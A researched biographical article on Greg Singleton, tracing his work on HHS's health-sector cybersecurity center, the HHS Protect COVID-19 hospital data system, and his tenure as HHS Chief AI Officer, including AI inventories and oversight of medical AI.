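# Greg Singleton, Chief AI Officer of the US Department of Health and Human Services from 2022 to 2024

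## Education, first government work and the health cybersecurity center, to 2020

Greg Singleton was Chief AI Officer of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) from February 2022 until about May 2024. He moved from the Department of Energy in 2017 to HHS, where he directed the cybersecurity center for the health sector and then worked on COVID-19 data systems. He now advises clients on AI as a founding partner of Octet Strategies.

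HHS oversees much of American health care. According to the trade publication Healthcare Dive, its agencies include the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees the safety of food, drugs and medical devices; the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which works to detect and prevent illness; and the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the large public insurance programs. The department's Chief Information Officer (CIO) is in charge of its information technology. The CIO's office leads the building of IT infrastructure, including cybersecurity, across HHS and its agencies, according to *HHS Defined Roles and Responsibilities, but Can Further Improve Collaboration* (2021), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. Singleton's jobs at HHS, up to and including his appointment as Chief AI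 Officer, were all in or attached to that office.

A Chief AI Officer promotes a department's use of artificial intelligence and manages the risks of that use. HHS named its first, Oki Mek, in December 2020, and Singleton took the post in 2022. *Greg Singleton*, a short biography from AHIP, the trade association of US health insurers, lists his duties as promoting "strategic applications of AI" and coordinating the department's AI strategy.

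### Education and the Department of Energy

Singleton is from Ohio. According to AHIP, he earned a bachelor's degree in systems engineering from the University of Virginia and two master's degrees from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), one in political science and one in technology and policy. He also completed the Executive Fellows program at the Harvard Kennedy School.

MIT's archive holds a 2007 thesis by a Gregory R. Singleton for that same pair of master's degrees, so the author is almost certainly the same man. Singleton (2007) examined whether the public would accept carbon capture and storage, in which operators trap carbon dioxide and pump it underground. He started from the premise that experts tend to treat risk as an objective, measurable fact, while the general public's sense of risk is socially constructed. After reviewing the existing risk assessments for likelihood,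 impact and uncertainty, he predicted that people would eventually regard underground storage as no worse than the fossil fuel technologies they already live with, but only after full-scale demonstrations.

The other half of the thesis used a poll to test whether offering people $100 a year would make them more willing to accept a gas pipeline, a nuclear plant or a coal plant near their home. The offer had little net effect, and Singleton concluded that compensation does not improve public opinion. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one rather small sum. He and his two thesis advisers later turned the part on risk into a journal article, *Public risk perspectives on the geologic storage of carbon dioxide* (Singleton, Herzog and Ansolabehere, 2009), whose forecast was much the same.

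BIO's *Greg Singleton*, a 2026 conference biography from the biotechnology industry's trade association, is the only evidence so far that he has an MBA. It puts "MS, MBA" after his name but does not give the school or year of the MBA. AHIP's biography lists his degrees one by one and does not include an MBA, so he may have earned it after that biography appeared.

The record of his time at the Department of Energy is just as thin. AHIP lists him as a senior advisor in the Secretary's policy office but gives no dates or description of his work. *Greg Singleton*, a profile from the technology analyst firm Constellation Research, describes him as a "policy professional" with expertise in the energy sector, critical infrastructure, cybersecurity, and the workings of Congress and the executive branch. The wording reads like his own, and it emphasizes policy and program management more than computing.

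### The center that HC3 replaced

Singleton joined HHS in October 2017, Johnson reported in the government technology outlet MeriTalk when HHS promoted Singleton in 2022. According to AHIP, he came to start an office that would improve cybersecurity in the health sector. HHS already had such an office at the time, but it was in disarray.

This was the Healthcare Cybersecurity and Communications Integration Center, or HCCIC. HHS announced it in April 2017 to analyze cyber threats and warn the health industry about them in real time. A month later, the WannaCry ransomware attack disrupted Britain's National Health Service. The United States had far fewer victims, and HHS gave HCCIC part of the credit. In September, the department removed the two people who ran the center. Leo Scanlon, the deputy chief information security officer, was put on administrative leave, and the director, Maggie Amato,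 soon resigned. Davis reported in *HHS cybersecurity center so unstable staff don't know if it exists* that HHS alleged ethics violations, while Scanlon said the accusations were a response to whistleblowing. The HHS inspector general later acknowledged an investigation involving the center.

Before Singleton took over, the center's acting director in February 2018 was Al Roeder, a forensics specialist at HHS, according to HSToday's *Beleaguered Healthcare Cybersecurity Center Gets New Chief*. That June, leaders of the House and Senate health committees from both parties wrote to the HHS Secretary that hospitals and companies "no longer understand whether the HCCIC still exists," or who was running it. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Congressional Leaders Call Out HHS Leaders on Healthcare Cybersecurity Center* (2018), the lawmakers also worried that HHS was supposed to help hospitals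 under attack but also regulated them, so a hospital that asked for help might invite an enforcement action.

On October 29, 2018, HHS opened the Health Sector Cybersecurity Coordination Center, or HC3. An HHS spokesperson confirmed to Federal Times (*HHS opens renamed cyber center after management debate*, 2018) that HC3 was HCCIC under another name, and GAO treats it the same way. Davis, in *HHS kills HCCIC cyber command center, aligns with Homeland Security*, saw more of a break, because HC3 was to work with a wider set of partners, including the Department of Homeland Security. Either way, "start an office" overstates Singleton's task. HHS relaunched a damaged center a year after he arrived, and the launch reports in Federal Times and elsewhere quote more senior officials and do not mention him. He may well have done much of the work of building HC3, and he was its director by 2019.

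HHS also had to decide which office should run the center. Some wanted it under the Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response, who coordinates the response to health emergencies and, unlike the CIO, has authority to deal with organizations outside the department. Those who favored the CIO feared that an outward-facing center would duplicate the work of Homeland Security. The center stayed in the CIO's office. HHS defends that choice in its *HC3 FAQ*, saying that the best place to find cybersecurity experts is on teams that do cybersecurity.

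### How HC3 worked

HC3 had no authority over hospitals, so it depended on information that others chose to share. A hospital or device maker that noticed something suspicious could write to the center's inbox. HHS's internal incident response team passed on what it learned from defending the department's own networks, and HC3 exchanged information with Homeland Security. The center's staff evaluated this information and compared it with other reports to see whether an incident was part of something larger. HC3 warned the whole sector about general threats through alerts, white papers and briefings, and notified an institution directly if a threat was aimed at it alone. HHS's *HC3 About Us* dates from after Singleton's time there, but its mission statement is the one he presented in 2019, including the promise to help organizations "regardless of organizations' technical capacity," which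 matters most for small hospitals with no security staff.

This work depended on hospitals being willing to share information. Singleton addressed their fear of doing so at a health security conference in Boston in 2019, which Miliard covered in *HHS cybersecurity leader describes the active threats on agency's radar*. "You regulate us. Why would I talk with you?" he said, playing the part of a hospital employee in the audience. He answered by citing a provision of federal law, 6 U.S.C. 1501(3). As he explained it, an organization outside the federal government that gives "cyber threat indicators" (technical traces of an attack, such as the internet address it came from) to an appropriate federal body is sharing them voluntarily, and the government may not pass them on for specific regulatory purposes. HC3 would therefore not report a hospital's weakness to the Office for Civil Rights, the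 part of HHS that enforces the health privacy and security rules.

The provision is part of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, and HHS set up HC3 in response to the same law. Strictly speaking, the limit on regulatory use is in section 1504, while section 1501 contains the act's definitions. Singleton also said, "Voluntary information sharing is separate and apart from regulatory information sharing," which implies that hospitals still had to report whatever their regulators already required.

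Singleton's best example of the system at work began when a partner organization found another institution's master login credentials for sale on the dark web, the part of the internet where criminals trade anonymously. A buyer could use such credentials to log in as an administrator, which ordinary defenses may not detect. The partner told HHS. Singleton said that within four hours of HC3 hearing about the credentials, his group had helped reach the institution's CIO and security teams, who stopped an imminent attack. The credentials may have been on sale for longer than that. Singleton did not name the institution, at least in Miliard's report, so the claim that an attack was imminent rests on his word. Still, the case shows how a center like HC3 can help by knowing whom to contact when one organization has information that another needs.

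He told the Boston audience about two other cases. A surgeon's website had tried to load TrickBot malware onto visitors' computers, and HHS security teams noticed because the site was trying to communicate with the department. HC3 and the inspector general's office explained the problem gently ("we're not mad at you"). HC3 had also helped in a multi-agency investigation that ended in an arrest for damaging a protected computer.

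Most of his advice that day was basic. He said hospitals should install updates for known flaws in their remote-access software and in Windows. Researchers had counted roughly 68,000 American machines still vulnerable to one Windows flaw, BlueKeep. He also said hospitals should check for equipment they had forgotten about. About 200 medical imaging systems holding millions of patient records were exposed to the internet, and many of their owners might not have known it.

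### The pandemic year

During the pandemic, attackers used information about COVID-19 as bait. GovCIO Media's *How HHS' Cyber Threat Center Pushed Comms Strategies Amid COVID-19* reported a talk in which Singleton described a malicious copy of the Johns Hopkins University map of COVID-19 cases that criminals were selling on the dark web. It showed people real information about the virus but also delivered malware. HC3 sent out an alert. Singleton did not think the methods were especially new, but the volume of attacks had risen, with so many people working from home who might click on something malicious.

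In the same talk he described the largest episode of his time at HC3, a concerted effort in November 2020 to compromise as many as 400 hospitals across the country. HC3 worked with the FBI, the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and others to spread the warning and "get some other actions in place," and he said they "were able to mitigate quite a bit of damage." He did not say how many hospitals the attackers got into or how many the warning saved. The GAO audit partly supports his account. It records that CISA, the FBI and HHS issued a joint advisory on October 28, 2020 about ransomware, malicious software that locks up a victim's data until the victim pays. The advisory covered the criminals' methods and the steps hospitals should take. The timing suggests that it concerned the same campaign, in which case the joint warning is well documented, but there is little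 evidence of how much damage it prevented.

GAO's auditors worked from November 2019 to June 2021, which covered about the last year of Singleton's time in charge of HC3 and some months afterwards. They found that HHS had clearly defined the center's responsibilities, and that the center sent out alerts, white papers and briefings during the pandemic. But they criticized the alerts for telling hospitals how to reduce a threat without including the details a security team would need to act immediately, such as the internet address an attacker was using. A private-sector representative told GAO that companies would benefit from more of these details.

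Another HHS body, the Healthcare Threat Operations Center, already had these details. It operated in the same division as HC3 and included such data in its reports for HHS, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Defense Health Agency, but it did not routinely share them with HC3. One of its senior officials told the auditors that it rarely had anything suitable to share. The department's chief information security officer replied that the two centers coordinated at daily meetings, but the meeting notes that HHS provided contained no evidence of this. GAO attributed the gap partly to HHS's written procedures, which did not specify how the two centers should work together. That makes it hard to blame Singleton alone for the failure. It still bears on his claims for the center, because although warning one institution in four hours is a real service, the warnings that went to everyone lacked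 this information.

HC3 continued after Singleton's time as director. HHS chose a new branch chief for it in April 2022, according to G2Xchange Health's *HHS taps Branch Chief for HC3* (2022). It is less clear whether HC3 still does the same work. HHS kept the center's pages on its website under Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., but it last reviewed the descriptions of HC3's work in December 2022 and March 2023. On April 1, 2025, the department laid off more than 150 people in the CIO's office, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Cybersecurity contracts at risk as HHS cuts 150 IT workers* reported. They included staff who oversaw operations at the internal incident response team, one of the sources that HC3 drew on.

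## Running hospital data programs during COVID-19

In January 2021, Singleton moved from HC3 to become a senior advisor to the CIO, according to MeriTalk. His full title was Senior Advisor for National Security and Advanced Research, but the work he described in public was about COVID-19. He described it that May in testimony to a federal advisory committee, printed in HITAC's *Health Information Technology Advisory Committee Meeting Transcript* (2021). He was program manager for the hospital data programs and represented the CIO's office on the Data Strategy and Execution Workgroup, in which several agencies coordinated the collection and analysis of pandemic data.

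HHS launched HHS Protect, its main system for COVID-19 hospital data, in April 2020. Singleton was still at HC3 then, so he was not mainly responsible for building the system or for its difficult first months.

### How the data reached HHS Protect

HHS Protect began as a CDC prototype that combined the agency's many separate streams of data. CDC staff made it early in the pandemic using software from Palantir, a company known for its work with American intelligence agencies. They had trouble giving secure access to people outside the agency, such as the White House Coronavirus Task Force, so they handed the prototype to Jose Arrieta, then the department's CIO. The Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, reported in 2020 that Arrieta's team had a working platform five days later. The team assembled it from eight pieces of commercial software. HHS bought the Palantir software for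 $24.9 million without competitive bidding, citing the emergency.

Most hospitals sent their figures to HHS Protect through a portal run by TeleTracking, a private contractor. Hospital employees entered the number of beds that were staffed and occupied, the number of COVID-19 patients admitted and the number who had died. On Wednesdays they also reported the hospital's supplies of protective equipment and COVID-19 drugs. Some hospitals set up automatic feeds, and others reported to their state, which passed the figures on. By June 2021 hospitals had 116 questions to answer, some of them optional, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021), an audit of the system.

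HHS Protect stored the answers in Palantir's Foundry software and combined them with other data. Algorithms flagged suspicious numbers and suggested replacements, usually based on the hospital's seven-day average. A team met daily to decide which replacements to accept and which figures to ask the hospital or state about. The HHS Data Council (2025), whose workgroup interviewed 82 people about the pandemic response, found that the team made only about 100 changes a day, out of roughly 130 items for each of 6,000 hospitals. However, this kind of check misses wrong figures that look plausible. HHS did not begin checking most of the data systematically until December 2020, eight months after the launch.

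Officials could see the figures within a day or two of the date they described. In 2020, for example, HHS used them to allocate remdesivir, then a scarce COVID-19 treatment. Under the final method, each state's share of the drug matched its share of the country's hospitalized COVID-19 patients over seven days.

### The dispute over the CDC's role

Hospitals had long reported infections to the CDC's National Healthcare Safety Network (NHSN), and in March 2020 Vice President Pence asked them to report their COVID-19 figures there too. When HHS launched HHS Protect in April, it kept the NHSN as one of five ways to report, but it removed that option on July 15.

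HHS officials explained the switch to GAO by saying that the NHSN's hospital data were incomplete and that the CDC could not add questions about remdesivir quickly enough. The White House task force had wanted the new questions within four days. The CDC replied that it needed longer to comply with the Paperwork Reduction Act, which generally requires agencies to take steps such as seeking public comment before they collect information. Robert Redfield, then the CDC's director, and Arrieta defended the switch in joint public remarks, saying that the CDC had agreed to it and that it would reduce duplicate reporting.

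Many people in public health saw the switch as political interference with the CDC. Current and former members of a federal advisory committee on infection control criticized it in a letter to the *New York Times*, FedScoop reported. Tom Frieden, who led the CDC under President Obama, told the Center for Public Integrity that the lesson of past emergencies was to expand the best existing system, and that Americans would be safer if the government chose to "build on, not bypass," the public health system. An anonymous CDC official compared the switch to replacing a veteran team with rookies, and said the TeleTracking data sometimes showed a hospital with a negative number of patients.

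The critics had some evidence for their worries about data quality. An investigation by the journal *Science*, summarized in Becker's Hospital Review, found that HHS Protect's figures often differed from those of states and health systems. On November 16, 2020, HHS Protect showed 71 percent of hospital beds full in one state, while another federal system showed 91 percent. The discrepancies mattered because HHS used the data to decide where to send supplies.

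But hospitals' participation improved. In September 2020, CMS made reporting a condition of payment from Medicare and Medicaid, which few hospitals can do without. HHS officials told GAO that more than 80 percent of hospitals were reporting by November. So the worst of the disruption was over by the time Singleton became senior advisor. The American Hospital Association wrote in February 2021 that the process had reached "a modicum of stability" after sudden and confusing changes. It still disputed the department's estimate that reporting took 1.5 hours a day, writing that one person might need that long to submit the data, but many more people and departments had to gather it.

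### His testimony in May 2021

On May 13, 2021, Singleton appeared before the Health Information Technology Advisory Committee (HITAC), which advises HHS on health technology. He credited HHS Protect to colleagues across the government. He asked the members to consider how many weeks or months the public would have waited for the results of a government health report in December 2019. By contrast, he could now give them national figures for the previous day, when 33,689 COVID-19 cases were recorded and 35,023 people were in the hospital with the disease.

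According to Singleton, 17,000 people entered data for about 6,000 hospitals and 2,000 sites that provided COVID-19 treatments, and 64 percent of them used some form of automation. More than 3,000 people at the CDC, the White House, the Defense Department, states and tribes used the platform directly, and tens of thousands more used it indirectly. It received 500,000 data points a day, or about 83 per hospital, which is plausible given the number of questions. In the transcript, he also reports "200,004 records a month," probably a transcription error, like "palatine platform" for Palantir. One record a day from each of the 8,000 sites would make about 240,000 a month.

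He also said that 97 percent of hospitals reported "all data elements every day." This cannot be literally true, because HHS asked for some items only weekly and made others optional. He may have meant the items that HHS required each day. GAO's figures for June 2, which come from HHS's own dashboard, show at least 95 percent of hospitals reporting in every state except Alaska and Colorado. They count any hospital that reported some capacity data, so they confirm that nearly all hospitals took part but don't show how many reported every item.

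Singleton's largest claim was that HHS now had "the largest, most comprehensive public health data system the world has ever seen." He did not compare it with any other system. Earlier in the same hearing, Frieden had praised Britain for its "terrific data" on large numbers of patients and said the United States had nothing like it outside a few integrated health systems. HHS Protect covered nearly every American hospital and held more than 200 datasets, but according to officials it contained no personal information on patients. It could show that a county's intensive care beds were filling up, but not what happened to the people in them. Singleton had good reason to be proud of its daily figures on hospital capacity, but his claim that it was the most comprehensive system in the world is much harder to defend.

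Most of Frieden's testimony was about public health data in general. He listed at least eight areas, including hospital bed tracking, in which the pandemic had tested American systems and "found [them] wanting." He wanted a publicly funded platform, built on common standards, that would be a joy to use. Singleton repeated that phrase and presented HHS Protect as such a platform.

Clem McDonald, a member of the committee, then asked Singleton whether a system that worked so well wouldn't solve some of the problems that people wanted to build new systems for. Singleton first conceded that the government had not had such systems when the pandemic began. "That is on us," he said. He thought the platform could be adapted to other purposes, but said that people had united around COVID-19 and that someone would have to decide what to add next.

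The states' representatives were warier. Michael Fraser, chief executive of the Association of State and Territorial Health Officials, had told the committee that the obstacles were "political science problems, not computer science problems," because Congress funds public health one disease at a time and each state has its own rules on data. He also objected to treating states as only a source of data for Washington. A speaker replied to Singleton that hospitals had reported straight to the federal government during COVID-19, so states had to get their own data back afterward, and some built duplicate systems whose numbers did not match. The speaker called the system a proof of concept that everyone supported, but said many states would want to discuss these problems before anyone called it best practice. The transcript attributes these remarks to Mark McClellan, a health policy scholar at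 Duke University, but their content suggests that the speaker was probably Fraser.

Anne Zink, Alaska's chief medical officer, was more enthusiastic about this part of the response. The federal government had dealt with the hospitals so her small department didn't have to, then gave it access to the results. Ian Williams of the CDC said the country's data systems overall "did not perform well," but he counted HHS Protect among the successes. Williams worked on the same interagency group as Singleton, so his praise is not independent, though it shows that some people at the CDC valued the platform.

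### Who used the data

GAO published its audit three months after the hearing. HHS officials told the auditors that since October 2020 they had used the data to spot about 2,600 possible shortages of beds, staff or supplies. By their count, states resolved about 1,500 of these after an alert, about 100 required federal help, such as a medical team, and the rest needed no action. Two of the three states that GAO interviewed described problems with the alerts. Officials in one said that the shortages were over by the time HHS called. Officials in the other said that the data could show a false shortage because hospitals in the same system share supplies.

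Florida, Iowa and New Jersey all relied on their own data. One received bed figures automatically every ten minutes. Epidemiologists' associations told GAO that HHS Protect lacked the detail their members needed to investigate cases. HHS replied that at least five states depended on the platform and that several hundred people in other states had used it. It seems to have been most useful to the federal government and to states without a good system of their own.

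Outsiders also complained that they could not see enough of the data. In 2020, the Center for Public Integrity found that the public website showed little besides figures on hospital beds. The White House used HHS Protect to write reports for governors, but released neither the reports nor the national data on cities' test results used in them. Officials said that some companies had supplied data on condition that it stay secret, and that figures from a small county might reveal who was ill. Wilbert van Panhuis, an epidemiologist at the University of Pittsburgh who was seeking access for 600 researchers, called the platform "a big leap forward" but was disappointed that its designers had not planned for people like him. By June 2021, HHS was publishing bed figures for individual hospitals, which partly addressed the complaint.

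### The return to the CDC

In February 2022, when Singleton became Chief AI Officer, HHS transferred management of the hospital data program to the CDC. Steenhuysen and Taylor (2022) reported in *Exclusive-U.S. seeks to expand Trump-era COVID data collection under CDC* that the Biden administration wanted to extend the program to other infectious diseases, based on a draft of the rules. That August, HHS announced that hospitals would go back to reporting through the NHSN and that TeleTracking's contract would expire at the end of the year, according to AHA's *Hospital COVID-19 Data Reporting will Transition to CDC This December* (2022). TeleTracking had received more than $50 million over two years. Hospitals criticized this change too, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CDC to regain control of hospital pandemic data despite criticism*.

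The switch on December 15, 2022, returned hospital data collection to the CDC, which had lost the job in July 2020 and now received much fuller data than it had collected then. According to AHA's *Reminder* (2022), HHS made no substantive changes to the questions. The Medicare rule still required hospitals to answer them. The public HHS Protect website stopped updating its COVID-19 data on February 2, 2023, according to a government notice reproduced by Dateno, a catalog of data sources.

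### The lessons he drew for AI

Singleton discussed the pandemic again as Chief AI Officer, in a keynote on May 1, 2023 (ATARC, *GITEC Agenda*, 2023), at a government technology conference in Annapolis. MeriTalk reported him as saying that "AI data integration tools" had helped identify patients for the first vaccine trials, shown where masks, ventilators and drugs were available, and forecast where hospitals would need them. He said the tools were not "particularly novel, but they were critical."

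MeriTalk paraphrased him as crediting "his team" with this work. But HHS was using the platform to find trial patients in 2020, before he became senior advisor, so Arrieta's staff and the CDC deserve at least some of the credit.

Singleton thought that AI could now speed up the release of health data. During the pandemic, a team of experts reviewed the figures every day, and he said AI tools could do that screening. If health systems could also share data in real time while protecting privacy, he said, the result might be "something like real-time disease detection."

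Singleton thought HHS achieved more during COVID-19 because its leaders told everyone to work together and agencies were willing to rethink their data-sharing agreements and how they collected data. He did not see technology as the main limit. "In many cases, it's a question of what we set out to do," he said. The history of HHS Protect largely supports him, since its builders used commercial software and the hardest disputes were over who should collect the data and how. But ambition and new agreements were not enough to get hospitals to report. Reporting rose after CMS tied it to Medicare and Medicaid payments, which MeriTalk's account of his talk does not mention.

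## Chief AI Officer, 2022 to 2024

Singleton became Chief AI Officer on February 28, 2022, according to Johnson. Alder, in *HHS names acting chief AI officer as it searches for permanent official*, puts the change in March. He succeeded Oki Mek, who had left two days earlier for a private-sector job after a little over a year in the post. Karl Mathias became CIO, and Singleton's superior, on March 14. Mathias was the eighth person to run that office in seven years, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

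### The strategy and the office he inherited

HHS had published an AI strategy in January 2021, soon after naming Mek. The seven-page document consisted mostly of ambitions. HHS wanted its agencies to adopt AI more quickly, oversee its use in the health industry and fund research that relied on it. The strategy also set up an AI Council, with Mek as one of its leaders. GovCIO Media & Research's *HHS Establishes ‘AI Ambition’ in New Strategy* lists the council's four areas of work: preparing the workforce for AI, encouraging research, giving more people access to basic AI tools, and promoting ethical use.

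The Chief AI Officer's firmest duties came from Executive Order 13960, which the White House issued in December 2020 to promote trustworthy AI in government. Perryn Ashmore, then the CIO, said Mek would produce a yearly inventory of AI uses, represent HHS on interagency bodies and check that the department's existing AI systems complied with the order. Mek's office also planned to start pilot projects, develop a standard framework for trustworthy AI and set up a "community of practice" where staff could learn about AI, according to Nextgov's *HHS Makes Strategic Moves to Achieve Ultimate ‘Artificial Intelligence Ambition’* (2021).

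Much of this was unfinished when Mek left. GovForum (2022), a repost of FedScoop's article on his departure, lists the inventory among the tasks left to his successor. Mek had also wanted a virtual sandbox where staff could experiment with AI on a small scale. That would have required more money, a larger team and "convening authority," presumably the power to bring the department's agencies together. He had asked for all three, but it is unclear whether HHS gave them to him or to Singleton.

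The Office of the Chief AI Officer was part of the CIO's office. The only staff member who can be identified is Sanja Basaric, its AI program lead. AFFIRM's *Sanja Basaric*, an undated biography from an association of federal technology managers, says she helped oversee the AI strategy and expand the department's use of trustworthy AI. Those duties closely match Singleton's. The office's size and budget are unknown, though Mek's requests suggest he thought both were too small.

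Singleton was also not formally responsible for some of the work that came with his title. Executive Order 13960 required each agency to designate a "responsible AI official" to oversee its AI plans and manage its inventory. As of September 2023, that official at HHS was the CIO, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an audit of 23 federal agencies. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which replaced the position with that of Chief AI Officer.

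### The AI use case inventory

A use case is a specific problem that an agency uses AI to solve, or plans to. Staff enter each one on a standard form, giving its name, the office in charge, a contact, a summary of what the AI does, and whether the public may see the entry. They also choose a stage, from "planned" to "in production" for more than a year. The department sends the full list to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and publishes the entries it can release. The order excludes classified and sensitive uses, and research and development. The 2023 form also asked who had developed each system, when work began, and whether the system complied with the order.

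The quality of a list made this way depends on what people report. NASA told GAO that it relied on its AI practitioners to "report faithfully." Other agencies blamed their errors on staff mistakes or on different readings of the instructions.

HHS reported 87 AI use cases for fiscal year 2022, the fourth most among the agencies GAO examined, and marked 52 as public. GAO counted a use case as undisclosed if the agency didn't say whether it was public, so HHS may not have meant to withhold all of the other 35. HHS counted 163 use cases in 2023 and 271 in 2024. It reported 447 for 2025, more than any other agency, according to Government Executive (2026).

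The first two lists date from Singleton's tenure, and HHS published the third after replacing him. The totals rose sharply, but part of the increase probably came from better reporting. OMB clarified and expanded its instructions for 2024, and FedScoop's *HHS reports 66% increase in AI uses as agencies release inventories* said observers expected longer lists that year as a result. The entries also range from ideas to finished systems. Of the 271 use cases in 2024, 104 were in operation and 16 had been retired. FedScoop found that more than half of the 2025 use cases were still pilots or not yet deployed.

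GAO found that HHS's 2022 list left out some of the required information, used labels for the stage of a project that were not on the form, and included research projects. Fifteen of the 20 agencies that submitted lists made mistakes of some kind. HHS avoided two of the more embarrassing ones, which were to list the same use twice and to list software that was not AI. The rule on research was also confusing. The Department of Veterans Affairs pointed out that the official guidance allowed research projects that had led to a product, such as a paper, and GAO withdrew that criticism of the department's list but not of HHS's.

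More seriously, HHS had no plan for updating the inventory each year and for fixing or retiring any AI system that broke the order's rules. The plan was due in August 2022, about six months after Singleton took the job. More than a year later, HHS was one of four agencies that told GAO they were working on one or intended to. HHS did better on a separate requirement, to review its powers to regulate AI and plan how to use them. Of the six agencies that reported having such powers, only HHS and the Justice Department had written this plan. GAO does not date the HHS plan, so HHS may have written it before Singleton's appointment.

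HHS agreed with both of GAO's recommendations, to correct the inventory and to write the missing plan. As of July 2024, GAO had received no update on either. HHS may have made progress without reporting it, but Singleton had led the AI office for about five of the seven months since the audit came out.

Singleton's share of the credit or blame for the lists is hard to determine. HHS describes the Chief AI Officer as the leader of the yearly inventory, so he was at least partly responsible for the 2022 and 2023 lists, together with the CIO. But the AI systems on them belonged to the agencies that built or bought them, so the increase from 87 entries to 163 does not show that he persuaded anyone to use AI, which was the other half of his job. The best evidence that he tried to is his public speaking, such as his 2023 keynote on the lessons of the pandemic.

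### Executive Order 14110 and the task force

Before President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, Singleton's office had dealt mainly with the department's own use of AI. The order also made HHS responsible for working out how to oversee AI throughout American health care. According to Healthcare Dive, HHS had to draw up a plan for assessing AI before it went on the market and monitoring its performance once doctors and hospitals were using it. A new HHS AI Task Force had 12 months from the start of its work to deliver the plan.

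The department's fullest early account of its plans came from Micky Tripathi, who led the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the HHS office that sets rules for electronic health records. In testimony to a House committee that December, Tripathi (2023) listed five priorities:

- writing policies and resources for the safe use of AI in health care, public health and human services
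- setting standards for assuring the quality and safety of health AI
- using grants and contracts to encourage responsible AI
- educating the public and health organizations
- using more AI within HHS itself

The last of these was closest to Singleton's existing job, and the second was probably the most ambitious. Tripathi said HHS intended to develop a comprehensive approach to quality assurance within 12 to 18 months, possibly supported by an AI safety program. It was considering testing AI products and monitoring for AI-related safety events, much as regulators already track harm from drugs.

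Singleton described the structure of the task force at the HIMSS health technology conference in Orlando in March 2024. It met monthly, and its members were mostly the heads of HHS agencies, including the FDA, CMS, the CDC, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and ONC. Eight working groups under them covered drugs and devices, research and discovery, critical infrastructure, biosecurity, public health, health care and human services, internal operations, and ethics and responsibility. The working groups raised questions and made suggestions, and the agency heads told them how to proceed.

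This arrangement addressed a weakness that Mek had identified, because people who could commit their agencies now met regularly to discuss AI policy. It also meant that the main decisions were not Singleton's to make. Alder reported that Tripathi co-chaired the task force. Tripathi said that Secretary Xavier Becerra had asked him to help coordinate the department's AI work. There is no evidence that Singleton also co-chaired the task force. He clearly knew its work well and spoke about it publicly for HHS, but it is not known whether he was a member, ran a working group or drafted any of its proposals.

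He told the HIMSS audience to expect listening sessions and perhaps a formal request for comment from industry. Without federal rules, AI developers and hospitals had begun to form their own groups to govern the technology. By then, the task force had coordinated work on guiding principles for addressing racial bias in health care algorithms, according to the College of American Pathologists' *New HHS Artificial Intelligence Health Care Task Force Begins to Form*.

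During Singleton's last months in the post, the task force worked on the strategic plan that the order required. HHS published the plan on January 10, 2025, about eight months after it replaced him. President Trump rescinded the order ten days later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health Care*. In December 2025, HHS released a new AI strategy based on the Trump administration's AI policies, which it credits to Clark Minor, then the acting Chief AI Officer.

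### His views on AI that changes after approval

Singleton's most detailed public remarks on the risks of AI in medicine also come from HIMSS, where he spoke on a policy panel on March 13, 2024. He was concerned with models that keep learning while doctors use them. He said HHS would have to develop "some sort of assurance, monitoring, risk-management practices" to "put a buffer around those, so we're comfortable with them."

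Singleton said that approving models that learn from each new patient was entirely different from approving the AI-based medical devices that the FDA already reviewed. When a device is fixed, hospitals use the same version that the manufacturer tested, so the test results still apply. A model that keeps learning may have changed a year later, possibly for the worse, and a regulator that examined it only before it went on sale would not find out.

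The FDA was already working on part of this problem. Tripathi told Congress about its draft guidance on "change control plans," in which a manufacturer sets out in advance how it will modify an AI device. In October 2023, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators had also published principles for these plans. The plans are well suited to updates that a company can foresee, but harder to write for a model that could change in almost any direction.

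Healthcare Dive reported that Singleton cited generative AI, which produces text or images, as an example of a constantly evolving model. Most chatbots change when the developer releases a new version rather than retraining themselves as people use them, so that description does not quite fit them. They are hard to approve mainly because a doctor can ask them about almost anything, so no test can cover every use.

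His distinction also leaves out a risk that Tripathi described to Congress. A model that never changes can still become unreliable if it is used on patients unlike those in its training data, or if doctors change how they work and record information. Singleton's proposed monitoring would therefore be useful for fixed devices too, but according to Healthcare Dive, he recommended it only for models that keep learning while in use.

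*HIMSS 2024* (2024) is a GovCIO Media & Research podcast interview with Singleton, recorded at the conference. According to its published summary, he discussed the main parts of the Chief AI Officer's role, where he expected AI to have the most impact at HHS, and some near-term goals for improving patients' health. The summary does not list those goals.

### The powers HHS already had

Congress had passed no general law on AI in health care, so Singleton looked to powers that HHS agencies already held. He gave four examples at HIMSS, none of them powers of his own office.

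CMS pays for Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare benefits. In 2023 it finalized a rule that, as Tripathi described it, requires an insurer to decide whether care is medically necessary based on the individual patient's circumstances, and forbids it to rely on an algorithm that ignores them. That leaves room for software that considers them. Healthcare Dive described the rule less exactly, as a ban on using AI to make coverage decisions in bulk. The rule took effect on January 1, 2024, and Singleton said CMS was exploring how else its authority over benefits and payments might apply to AI.

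Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health care. The Office for Civil Rights had proposed in August 2022 to apply it to decisions made with clinical algorithms, and Singleton said the office was looking at how the law could apply to AI. Tripathi told Congress about a model for managing the health of large groups of patients that was re-released because it turned out to have an unintended racial bias.

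ONC took a different approach, based on disclosure. In late 2023 it finalized a rule requiring government-certified health records software to include information on how any AI it uses to support doctors' decisions is maintained and updated. The rule had a very wide reach because 97 percent of hospitals and almost 80 percent of doctors' practices use certified software. But disclosure helps only if a hospital has someone who can judge the information, and small hospitals often don't.

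The FDA had the longest experience. By the time of the conference, it had cleared almost 700 medical devices that use AI, including software that helps doctors spot polyps during a colonoscopy. Its reviews test most directly whether a product works, but they cover only medical devices. Much of the AI that Tripathi described to Congress is used for other tasks, such as scheduling appointments or helping insurers decide whether to approve treatment.

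Singleton called these powers examples of "looking at what we have in our stable," and said they did not provide "the answer for what AI should be in 10 years." That was consistent with the department's official position. Tripathi had told Congress that HHS was reviewing how AI fit into its current rules and where it might need new authority from Congress.
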